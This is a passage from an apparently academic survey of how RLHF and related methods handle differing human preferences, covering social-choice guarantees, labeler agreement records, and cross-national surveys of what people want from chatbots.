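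Nash learning can still leave minorities unrepresented. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery gives it a probability of 100%, even if the votes are all 51 to 49. The lottery mixes responses only when the majorities conflict, and a KL penalty may then soften the result. Nash learning also needs good estimates of how often each response beats each other one. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) trains against an adversary that can alter those estimates within a set limit. In small games and language-model tests, this made the policies less sensitive to errors in the estimates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still counts some of the links between voting theory and such methods as early research.

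### How the guarantees relate to ordinary cases

The method with the better guarantee for the worst population isn't necessarily better for a typical one. In the earlier example of three condolences, 60 people rank A, B, C and 40 rank B, C, A. Suppose the 60 value A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the 40 value B at 1 and A at 0. Average utility is then 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A. If people choose decisively, RLHF picks B, while Nash learning, which has the better guarantee, picks A.

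A large ratio can also correspond to a small loss. In the population used to prove the limit of 2.34, the best response has an average utility of 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1, and failing to choose it lowers average utility by 0.013. Adding 0.5 to everybody's utility for every response would leave all the choices unchanged but cut the ratio to 1.03. The ratio also depends heavily on η, and Gölz and colleagues chose the 1% error rate behind η = 4.6 as an illustration rather than measuring it.

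Shirali and colleagues found that the Borda score and estimated average utility can favor different answers in survey data, as well as in constructed examples. They used a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, and estimated utilities for the four possible answers separately for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The most negative answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average utility. The Borda score ranked the answer next to it first, although that was only the second or third choice of each group. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons was enough to change the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question, but they found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. The utilities are estimated from how many people in each group gave each answer, so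 they are weak evidence about how strongly anyone felt.

### Do impossibility theorems rule out democratic alignment?

Condorcet described majority cycles in the eighteenth century, and Arrow's theorem shows that other voting rules have similar problems. In *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), Abhilash Mishra uses such theorems to argue that RLHF faces fundamental limits. He claims that, under fairly broad assumptions, no unique voting procedure exists for aligning AI systems democratically, and that a system aligned with everybody's values will always violate some private ethical preferences of an individual user. The second claim resembles a 1970 theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that giving each person the final say over a private matter can conflict with a unanimous preference. Mishra concludes that developers should have to disclose their voting rules and should build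 models for specific groups of users.

Countries choose governments by many different procedures, and the lack of a uniquely correct one doesn't make them all undemocratic. Arrow's theorem likewise lets designers choose which of its conditions to give up. Asking for a single winner instead of a full ranking doesn't help much, because, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* notes, a similar theorem covers that case. A lottery helps with cycles by leaving the final choice to chance, which seems more acceptable for a chatbot answering millions of people than for a country choosing one president.

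Arrow's theorem also assumes that people submit only rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* points out that the field has since studied grades, approvals and numerical utilities as well. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) cite 1977 work by d'Aspremont and Gevers that traces Arrow's result to the assumption that nobody can compare utilities between people. If such comparisons are possible to some extent, maximizing average utility becomes a possible rule. This is a good reply to Arrow, but it depends on knowing how strongly people feel, which anonymous comparisons leave out.

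Mishra's claim about private preferences applies most clearly when everyone gets the same policy. If a believer and a non-believer receive different condolences, neither person's preference has to override the other's, though this doesn't settle cases like the pet owner's question.

### What a little more information buys

Some of the missing information is easy to collect by asking each person the same question twice. In both of the populations described earlier, 55% of labels favor A. If everyone picks A 55% of the time, a person's two answers match 50.5% of the time. If a committed tenth almost always picks B, the two answers match 57% of the time on average. A developer who knows which labels came from the same person could therefore tell the two populations apart, provided people's first answers didn't influence their second.

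Halpern and colleagues survey recent proofs that build on this idea. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population, under mild conditions. The developer can then maximize average utility or choose a goal that gives more weight to people who would otherwise do badly. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues reach a similar result by asking each person to pick the best of three responses, which reveals how one person's preferences among several responses are related. InstructGPT's rankings contained even more information, but its reward model did not use information about which choices came from the same person.

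The extra labels help only some methods. Gölz and colleagues prove that, however many comparisons each person makes, their limit still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to every other by majority vote. RLHF and Nash learning are both such methods. In the paper's example, the response with the highest average utility can lose narrowly to every other response, so a developer who wants to maximize average utility must sometimes be willing to choose a response that loses every majority vote.

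Response times may provide the missing information without any identifiers. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, a standard model from psychology. In this model, a labeler's leaning wanders randomly as they weigh two responses, but it drifts toward the one they value more at a speed v equal to the difference in value. They choose when the leaning reaches a boundary at distance b on either side. People with strong preferences therefore tend to decide quickly. If the times aren't recorded, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry with choice sharpness 2b.

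Echenique and colleagues count each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, multiply it by a weight that depends on the response time t, and average the results. For very fast answers the weight is roughly b/t, which is a distance divided by a time, or a speed. They prove that with the right weights the average equals the population's average difference in value, whatever mix of people it contains and even if each person labels only one pair. They also show how to estimate b from the response times. In simulations and on an existing dataset of choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, the method did as well as a version given b in advance. Estimates based on choices alone stopped improving while they were still biased.

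The method has to assume that everyone shares the same boundary, because otherwise a hasty labeler would appear to have strong preferences. Reading time is also a problem, because while choosing between payments takes little reading, two long chatbot responses can take minutes to read, and most of that time is unrelated to how strongly the labeler prefers one. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems. Labelers who knew that faster answers counted for more could also exaggerate their preferences by clicking fast. Standard datasets don't yet include response times, so nobody knows how well the method would work on them, but recording the times would take almost no effort.

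### Limits of training directly on divided labels

Methods such as DPO skip the reward model, which makes differing preferences harder to handle. DPO's loss assumes that the average difference in utility between two responses determines how labels split. This is true if everyone has the same preferences, but when preferences differ, the split also depends on how much they vary, and more variation usually moves the split closer to even.

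Shirali and colleagues add a correction for this variation to DPO's loss. No standard method can estimate the variation from anonymous labels, but it can be estimated from pairs of labels given by the same person. These pairs show how often people who make a given choice on one comparison make a particular choice on another. The correction is approximate, so it improves on DPO but doesn't guarantee the best policy.

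They then ask what a developer could do with far better data, in which every type of user labels every pair. One loss function does lead to the policy with the highest average utility, after the usual KL penalty, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. Suppose three types of user pick A over B 90%, 60% and 30% of the time. They all pick A in

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 16.2%

of cases and all pick B in 2.8%. The odds of a unanimous A over a unanimous B are 5.8 to 1, and the logarithm of that number is exactly the sum of the three types' differences in value. Unanimous labels therefore contain the average that the developer wants. The other 81% of cases go to waste.

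Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, this waste is unavoidable for any loss that depends on the prompt and responses only through the probabilities the policy and the reference model give them. Such a loss can lead to the best policy only if it ignores every pair with a disagreement. With ten types, each equally likely to prefer either response, that would leave about one pair in 500. A developer can avoid the waste by fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards, but this gives up the simplicity that made direct methods attractive.

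### Guarantees for groups

All these guarantees concern the average over a whole population, so a method can meet them while serving some group very badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible guarantee to many groups at once. They assume that the chatbot has some information about its user, such as settings or saved instructions, and can adapt its response to that information.

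Training separately for each group is enough only when groups don't overlap, because a user who is a believer, a parent and a nurse can still receive only one response. Training separately for every combination of K groups could mean 2^K training problems, most of them with hardly any data. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that keeps a lottery for each group, combines the lotteries of whichever groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. As labels accumulate, the distortion for every group approaches η / (4σ(η) − 2) or less, measured against the best single lottery for that group. The number of groups hardly affects how many labels this takes, but smaller groups need more. A group that makes up 1% of users needs about 100 times as many labels in total as the whole population would.

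The guarantee improves when group membership predicts what people want. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite response, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it to them, the group's distortion approaches 1. Average utility across the whole population can also be higher than under any single lottery. For example, if two equally large groups have different favorites and value nothing else, a single lottery achieves an average utility of at most 0.5, while a policy that can tell the groups apart achieves 1. If membership is unrelated to preferences, the old limit still applies.

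Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. In the group that fared worst, average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Both losses are modest, but rating four coffees is very different from open-ended conversation. The developer also has to list the groups before training and know afterwards which of them each user belongs to. A religious minority that isn't on the list gets no guarantee of its own. A grieving user whose account contains nothing about religion would still get a response chosen for the other groups they belong to.

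## Labeling records: how often labelers disagree and why

The proofs assume that people's preferences differ. Records from real projects give some idea of how much labelers have disagreed, at least where two people judged the same pair of responses.

### Agreement in the early projects

The usual measure is the agreement rate, or how often two people judging the same pair of responses pick the same one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early chatbot on labels from crowd workers. Those workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor compared with similar projects.

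| Project | Between whom | Judging what | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Two labelers | Training comparisons | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | A labeler and a researcher | Summaries from one small model | 77% |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers | Summaries from the same small model | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two training labelers | Responses to varied prompts | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Two labelers who supplied no training data | Responses to varied prompts | 77% |
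| Anthropic's chatbot | A researcher and a crowd worker | About 320 pairs from conversations | 63% |

These rates depend on the pairs being compared as well as the people labeling them. In the summarization project, Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same policy. When they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Anthropic's sample may also have been hard, since its reward model was several points less accurate on that sample than on the full test set.

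*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports 38% agreement between its authors and labelers on Reddit summaries, where labelers picked the best of several summaries. With four to choose from, two people guessing at random would agree 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are two.

### Reading a rate of 73%

Chance agreement is 50%, so InstructGPT's 73% is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and Anthropic's 63% is about a quarter of the way.

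The rate also doesn't show whether labelers have different preferences or are each inconsistent in their own answers. To find out, a developer has to ask the same people about the same pairs again. If all labelers had the same preferences but each followed them only 84% of the time, two labelers would agree on 73% of pairs, and each would repeat their own answer on 73% too.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten participants to compare responses to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, then to judge 75 of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Participants could also call a pair about equal, which presumably counted as a change, so random answers would have matched less than 50% of the time.

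Ten people are a tiny sample, and InstructGPT's contractors, who had detailed instructions and did the work full-time, were probably more consistent. But if they had been as inconsistent as these ten, that alone could explain all their disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence of individual error. Taking the majority view of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, which would happen if some mistakes cancel out. However, the researchers had trained those labelers to agree with them, so the majority view may partly reflect that training.

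### Who the labelers were

OpenAI hired InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labeling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and Ouyang and colleagues compared these labels and rankings with their own, using 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers asked about topics and groups because they could not legally select for a demographically varied team.

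This selection may not explain why the contractors agreed as often as they did. The labelers who supplied no training data took no screening test, yet they agreed with one another more often than the screened contractors did, perhaps because they judged easier pairs.

Nineteen contractors answered a survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had a university degree. On the summarization team, 45% of those surveyed were American. Anthropic mainly used workers in the United States, and early on about 20 of them produced some 80% of the data, so one person's taste could account for around 4% of the labels.

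Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT partly reflects their own preferences, because they wrote the labeling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. They say it also reflects the preferences of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts and came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees. They don't claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences, and they consider it impossible to train one system that suits everyone. To save money, they usually had only one person label each comparison. They note that several labels per comparison would have helped them find the prompts on which no single model could please all the labelers.

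### Ten causes of disagreement

Two later datasets do have several labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labelers each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five labelers scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as split if labelers preferred different responses and at least one felt more than a slight preference. They found that 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. Agreement between labelers was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

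The researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of causes, and three of them then classified 50 new pairs from each. A disagreement can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
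| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

HelpSteer2 includes an unclear request for the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot described itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are fair readings of the request.

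In a MultiPref example of differing response styles, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the considerations in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person.

In one disagreement over refusals, labelers compared two responses to a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One declined, and the other called it a fascinating question and started helping.

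In the example of an error, the question was about finding a generator of a group in number theory, and one response named the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. Labelers can easily miss a mistake like this or disagree about how much it matters.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelers' mistakes, but the table doesn't quite establish this. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, and their classifications agreed only moderately (about 0.6 on the same kind of scale). Almost any two responses differ in length, so length is nearly always available as an explanation, while a careless click can't be detected from either response. The error class covers only faults in the responses, so it doesn't count labeling mistakes.

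Some splits would also occur without any difference in taste. If four labelers have identical preferences but each picks the better response only 84% of the time, they will split on half of all pairs. Strong preferences for opposite responses are better evidence of real differences, and they occur in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

### Reward models on split pairs

A reward model that captured such splits would give the two responses similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues trained several models on the two datasets, using either majority votes or every individual label, and also tested two large public reward models. In effect, they measured how often a randomly chosen pair with strongly split labels had a smaller reward gap than a randomly chosen pair from the rest. Guessing would score 50%. The models that gave each response a single reward scored between 40% and 49%,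 and training on every label didn't help.

A small gap between the scores of two responses can mean either that people disagree about which is better or that they all find them equally good. For one model trained to predict helpfulness scores, the average gap was 1.57 points where labelers agreed on a winner, 1.22 where they were split, and 0.86 where most called it a tie. The gap for split pairs was almost midway between the other two, and very slightly closer to the gap for clear wins.

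This finding and Anthropic's results can both be true. Bai and colleagues found that labelers picked a response about as often as their helpfulness model predicted. Suppose a model gives one response in each of ten pairs a 75% chance of winning. Labelers unanimously prefer that response in five pairs and are evenly split on the other five. Overall, they choose the predicted winner 75% of the time, which matches the model's prediction, although the prediction is wrong for every pair.

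The text contains some clues to which pairs will divide people. Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict both the average opinion and the spread of opinion. Their best versions scored between 58% and 65% on the same measure, and were about as good at picking the preferred response.

Developers also use language models as judges in place of people, and these models have a similar weakness. The judge in this study picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref's split pairs and 73% of the pairs where labelers agreed. When requests were unclear, it gave an average score of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked for clarification. A developer who uses such scores to choose models will tend to pick ones that ask fewer clarifying questions, even though a chatbot needs to ask them when, for example, it doesn't know whether a grieving user is religious.

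Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tried to estimate the missing disagreement for datasets that have one label per pair. They had a language model, Llama 3 70B, judge each training pair ten times. If it picked the first response k times, the pair got a margin of

m = |k − 5| / 5

which is 1 when all ten judgments agree, 0.4 for a 7 to 3 split and 0 for an even one. They then subtracted the margin inside the usual loss:

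loss = −ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

This trains the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores on pairs where the ten judgments agree. Meta's margin for Llama 2 worked similarly, but was based on how strongly labelers said they preferred one response.

For the test, three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. On prompts with several right answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On the subset from datasets the model hadn't trained on, it rose from 0.25 to 0.38. On prompts with a single right answer, it stayed at 0.80.

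The gains are modest, and the larger one comes from only 34 pairs, so it could be due to chance. The three people were also guessing what a population would prefer. Ten answers from one language model may vary for reasons unrelated to how people differ, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for using models this way is mixed.

### What instructions settle

Much of the disagreement is about length, format or what the user meant, and comparatively little is about right and wrong, but this depends on the prompts. Safety was a cause of 16% of the disagreements in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's tests of harmful requests, and of none in HelpSteer2. Only 1.1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgment, so even if labelers had agreed on those no more often than chance, the overall agreement rate would have fallen by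 about a quarter of a percentage point.

Clearer questions reduce disagreement. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that crowd workers agreed 62% of the time when asked which response was better overall. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69% and 67% of the time. Presumably some of them had been weighing the two qualities differently. With separate questions, labelers no longer have to weigh helpfulness against safety, but someone still has to, and in *Safe RLHF* the developers set the balance during training.

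Under the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations, labelers were usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They were to make an exception when one response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. This rule is sensible, but so are others that a developer could choose. Two labelers who follow the same instructions may give the same label even if they would personally make the trade-off differently, and their agreement will then look like a shared value.

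Instructions can also have unintended effects on a model. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward humility about what one can know. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. The researchers suspect that labelers had rewarded hedging and that the reward model learned to do the same.

Bai and colleagues, by contrast, mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping to benefit from a variety of views. This may be one reason for their low agreement rate, though they also did not select workers for agreement.

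A higher agreement rate is not always better. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that maximizing agreement can favor comparisons that teach a model only superficial differences. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not improve their reward model.

### People nobody hired

A candidate who ranked responses very differently from OpenAI's researchers was less likely to get the job, so such disagreements were less likely to reach the training data. The labelers who supplied no training data reveal little about these missing disagreements, because they came from the same vendors. A team might unanimously prefer the secular condolence because nobody on it is religious, and its records would look the same as those of a team from a country where everyone prefers it. More labels from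 the nonreligious team would measure that team's preferences more precisely but wouldn't show what other people prefer.

Labelers also judged on behalf of customers they had never met, usually from the prompt alone. Even a labeler who shares a customer's values may guess wrongly about what that customer wanted.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving extra weight to labelers from a minority group when a response particularly affects that group. This only works if the labeling team includes members of that group. To learn what people outside the team prefer, researchers have to ask people whom developers did not select, ideally in a representative sample.

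## Population surveys: how much preferences differ across people and countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first large dataset to link ratings of chatbots' responses in live conversations to detailed profiles of the people who gave them. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries described what they wanted from a chatbot, and most of them then rated responses from 21 models in a total of 8,011 conversations. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial in the participant's community. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. They received no guidance on what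 made a response good, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had detailed instructions.

### What people say they want

Before the conversations, participants used a similar slider to say how far they agreed that various qualities were important in a chatbot.

| It is important that a chatbot... | Mean (0 to 100) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| is helpful and relevant | 89 | 14 |
| is factual and informative | 89 | 16 |
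| writes well | 87 | 16 |
| is safe | 80 | 25 |
| summarizes several viewpoints | 76 | 20 |
| is creative | 70 | 22 |
| learns from the user and feels personal | 68 | 25 |
| reflects the user's values or culture | 54 | 26 |

Almost everyone wants a chatbot to be factual, but people differ widely on whether it should share their values. Presumably some want it to take their side and others want it to stay neutral. Giving every user a chatbot that shares their values would therefore please only some of them.

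These answers are only a rough guide to which responses people choose. After each conversation, participants said which qualities had mattered in picking their favorite response, and these reasons correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated earlier. Two people who both want factual responses can also disagree about which of two responses on abortion is more factual.

### Different people, same response

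Agreement rates among hired labelers could not show how much disagreement came from differences between people and how much from each person rating inconsistently. PRISM's data allow a small test. In 40 cases, at least two participants rated the same response to the same message, and their ratings differed by 35 points on average. In 44 cases, one participant received identical responses from two or more models, and the ratings differed by only 6 points on average, with a median of 1.

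This comparison may overstate how much more ratings vary between people than within one person's ratings. A participant usually saw the identical responses side by side, which made it easy to rate them alike, and different people may simply use the slider differently. Many of the cases were greetings, where it is hard to see what values were at stake. For example, eight people rated "Hello! How can I assist you today?" anywhere from 21 to 100. A few cases do involve religion. When three participants asked whether God exists and one model answered "yes", they rated the answer 71, 17 and 17.

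### Do groups prefer different models?

Kirk and colleagues counted how often each model's opening response beat another's and combined the results into a ranking. They then recalculated the ranking for one group of people at a time to see whether groups favor different models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall. The smallest Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those from Africa.

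The larger shifts come from small groups of about 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa. Even randomly drawn groups of 100 people produced such noisy results that no model clearly led the top ten. The rankings also changed with the subject of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects and poorly when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A group can therefore appear to prefer a model because of what its members like to discuss.

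A later project had many more participants. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each talked to two models at once and picked the better one. There were 28 models in all. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places. The figure was 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second and tenth. (*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the dataset has since grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models.)

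All three researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants for both projects, so they have an interest in showing that careful recruitment matters. The differences are also modest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear overall winner, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so a shift of a place or two may mean little. But about 72% of the conversations were requests for information, often about health, sports or technology. Democrats and Republicans may well agree on how a chatbot should explain knee surgery but disagree on how it should discuss abortion. Participants called it a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because most conversations never tested those qualities.

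### Who gets to choose

If preferences differ, the choice of labelers affects everyone who later uses the model. Ideally, researchers would train one model on each group's feedback and see how well it served other people. Kirk and colleagues ran a simpler test without training new models. They repeatedly drew a small group from PRISM's American participants, selected whichever of the 21 existing models that group rated highest on average, and then checked how the whole sample, or some part of it, had rated that model.

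Groups of 10, 20 or 50 people were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider sample liked less. Groups of 100 men also picked worse models for the wider sample than mixed groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 white participants picked models with slightly higher average satisfaction across the whole American sample than representative groups of the same size did, but those models were worse for participants who were not white.

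No model was most people's favorite. Among Americans, the most popular one was the favorite in 45% of the conversations where it appeared, usually against three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance.

The experiment has limits. The American sample had only about 230 people after the researchers rebalanced it to match the census, so it may be unusual in ways they didn't measure. Men may have picked different models than women did because they talked about different things. Choosing among finished models is also much less precise than training one, since each model already reflected its developer's decisions.

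PRISM also covers a narrower range of people than its 75 countries suggest. All participants spoke English and did paid online studies. About 42% came from the United States or Britain, and about 65% were white. The dataset probably understates how much the world's users differ, although the instruction to discuss controversial subjects tends to exaggerate those differences.

### A survey of 15,000 people

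Zhang and colleagues at Meta, who gave the example of the secular and religious condolences, ran a much larger survey for their Community Alignment project. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched it on race. Participants read everything in their country's main language, except in India, where half read Hindi and half read English.

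The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." For each prompt, a Llama model wrote several short responses that reflected different values. The researchers selected three by hand, two that leaned in opposite directions and one that was balanced. The fourth option was Llama's default response. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favorite response to each.

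Most of the analysis concerns two value dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, family and authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put autonomy and tolerance first. These two dimensions accounted for 70% of the prompts. A participant's position on the first dimension was their average score across its prompts, with 1 for picking a secular response, 0.5 for a balanced one and 0 for a traditional one. The second dimension was scored the same way.

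In every country, people's scores centered on "balanced" but spread in all directions. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which way each response leaned. In English, almost all the models leaned both secular and self-expressive. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' responses matched only 41% of people's scores. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. In Hindi, some moved toward traditional and survival values.

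### What the 41% means

The 41% figure is the share of people who scored, on each of the two dimensions, at least as high as the lowest score any model received on that dimension. It doesn't measure how often people would like a model's response.

The survey has more direct evidence on that question, and it favors the models. Americans picked Llama's default response 61% of the time, although it was one of four options, compared with 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues reasonably left these choices out of their main analysis, because the default response usually leaned secular or self-expressive, so including it would have given people two options at one end and one at the other. When they put the default responses back in, scores shifted toward self-expression, but many people in every country still scored on the survival side, and the balance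 between traditional and secular remained about even.

Leaving out the default choices also makes each person's score noisy. Of the 20 prompts an American saw, about 14 concerned the two dimensions. If that person picked the default 61% of the time, five or six choices remain, or about three for each dimension if the two were equally common. Scores from random picks among the other three responses would vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so some of the spread between people would appear even if none of them had stable values. Each model's score is much steadier because it averages the model's responses to all the relevant prompts.

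The scoring also treats people and models differently. A person scores 1 only by picking the response written to be secular, whereas a model scores 1 if GPT-4o rates its response as even slightly more secular than the balanced one. A model with a slight but consistent lean would therefore look extreme. GPT-4o's ratings matched the researchers' classification of the hand-selected responses 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and dimension. That is accurate enough to detect a strong lean, but not to compare models with each other.

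The gap in diversity between people and models is therefore probably smaller than the survey suggests, though this doesn't make the models diverse. The models are also no longer new; the most recent Claude model in the test dates from February 2025.

### A preference that no response expresses

A second measurement is more directly relevant to training. When models wrote four responses to an everyday prompt, a typical number for a labeler to compare, an average of only 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one survival response.

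Suppose a believer labels a set in which all four condolences are secular. The believer will still pick one, perhaps because it is warmer or shorter, and the label will look like any other. Nothing in the record shows that this person wanted something else. The same point holds in the mathematics of the reward model. Let part of a response's reward be w · s, where s measures how religious the response is and w is the weight that the labelers' choices are supposed to determine. If responses A and B are equally religious, this part cancels out of

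r(A) − r(B)

and the label has no bearing on w. A million such labels would have no bearing on it either.

Sampling more responses in the same way is an inefficient way to include traditional ones. If every response had the same independent chance of being traditional, a 15% chance of finding one in a set of four would imply a chance of about 4% per response. A set would then need about 23 responses to have a 60% chance of containing a traditional one. The chance must also vary between prompts, and where it is close to zero, even 23 responses would not help.

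Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, did not reliably help either. Zhang and colleagues found that more varied wording did not mean more varied values. GPT-4o wrote four responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and all of them began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Using many models adds little variety when most of them express similar values.

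### Writing candidates that differ on purpose

The remedy is to have one model write all four responses together and tell it to make them "represent diverse values". Each response then depends on the ones before it, so the model can avoid repeating them. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes a similar one less likely. With this instruction, the share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival response rose from 30% to 53%. The instruction didn't name those values, so the models could evidently write such responses but usually didn't by default. For the request to chat, GPT-4o now wrote one response that welcomed a break and another that suggested working on the task for five minutes first.

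To test whether this matters for training, the researchers took about 6,000 opening prompts from PRISM and collected three sets of candidate responses. The first came from a single Llama model sampled as usual, the second from PRISM's original mix of 21 models, and the third from the same Llama model writing deliberately different responses. GPT-4o labeled each set by picking the response that best expressed one chosen value. The researchers then trained two Llama models on the labels and had GPT-4o judge how often each trained model expressed that value more than the original did. A result of 50% means training made no difference. The table gives the results for the smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, after training with DPO.

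| Value to learn | One model, sampled as usual | 21 models | One model, deliberately different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Deliberately different responses written by one model gave better results than responses sampled in the usual way from 21 models, even for values that models already lean toward. They gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons, which covered four values, four ways of steering a model and two model sizes. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model toward survival values by showing it examples in the prompt, without training it.

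The DPO results are easier to interpret than the reinforcement learning results because almost all the DPO runs used the same value of β. In the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers usually gave the ordinary candidates a much heavier KL penalty, often 0.4 compared with 0.1 or less, to keep the runs from collapsing into refusals. The heavier penalty alone would have kept those models closer to where they started.

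GPT-4o both gave the labels and judged the results. This is mostly acceptable here because the test is whether training can pick up a labeler's preference from a given set of candidates, even if GPT-4o's idea of a traditional response is slightly off. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labeled themselves, GPT-4o scored 86% for the traditional-secular dimension and 78% for the other.

A more important limit is that each dataset in effect had only one labeler with one value. The experiment shows that a preference can be learned once the candidate responses express it, but not what happens when half the labelers hold the opposite preference. A standard reward model would still give each response one number, and adding candidates could also shift the Borda scores that number is based on.

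### What the new dataset contains

Zhang and colleagues used the method to collect a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 labelers in the same five countries. In the first round of each conversation, labelers chose among three deliberately different responses and one default response. In later rounds, all four responses were deliberately different. The researchers told labelers to judge only by their personal opinions.

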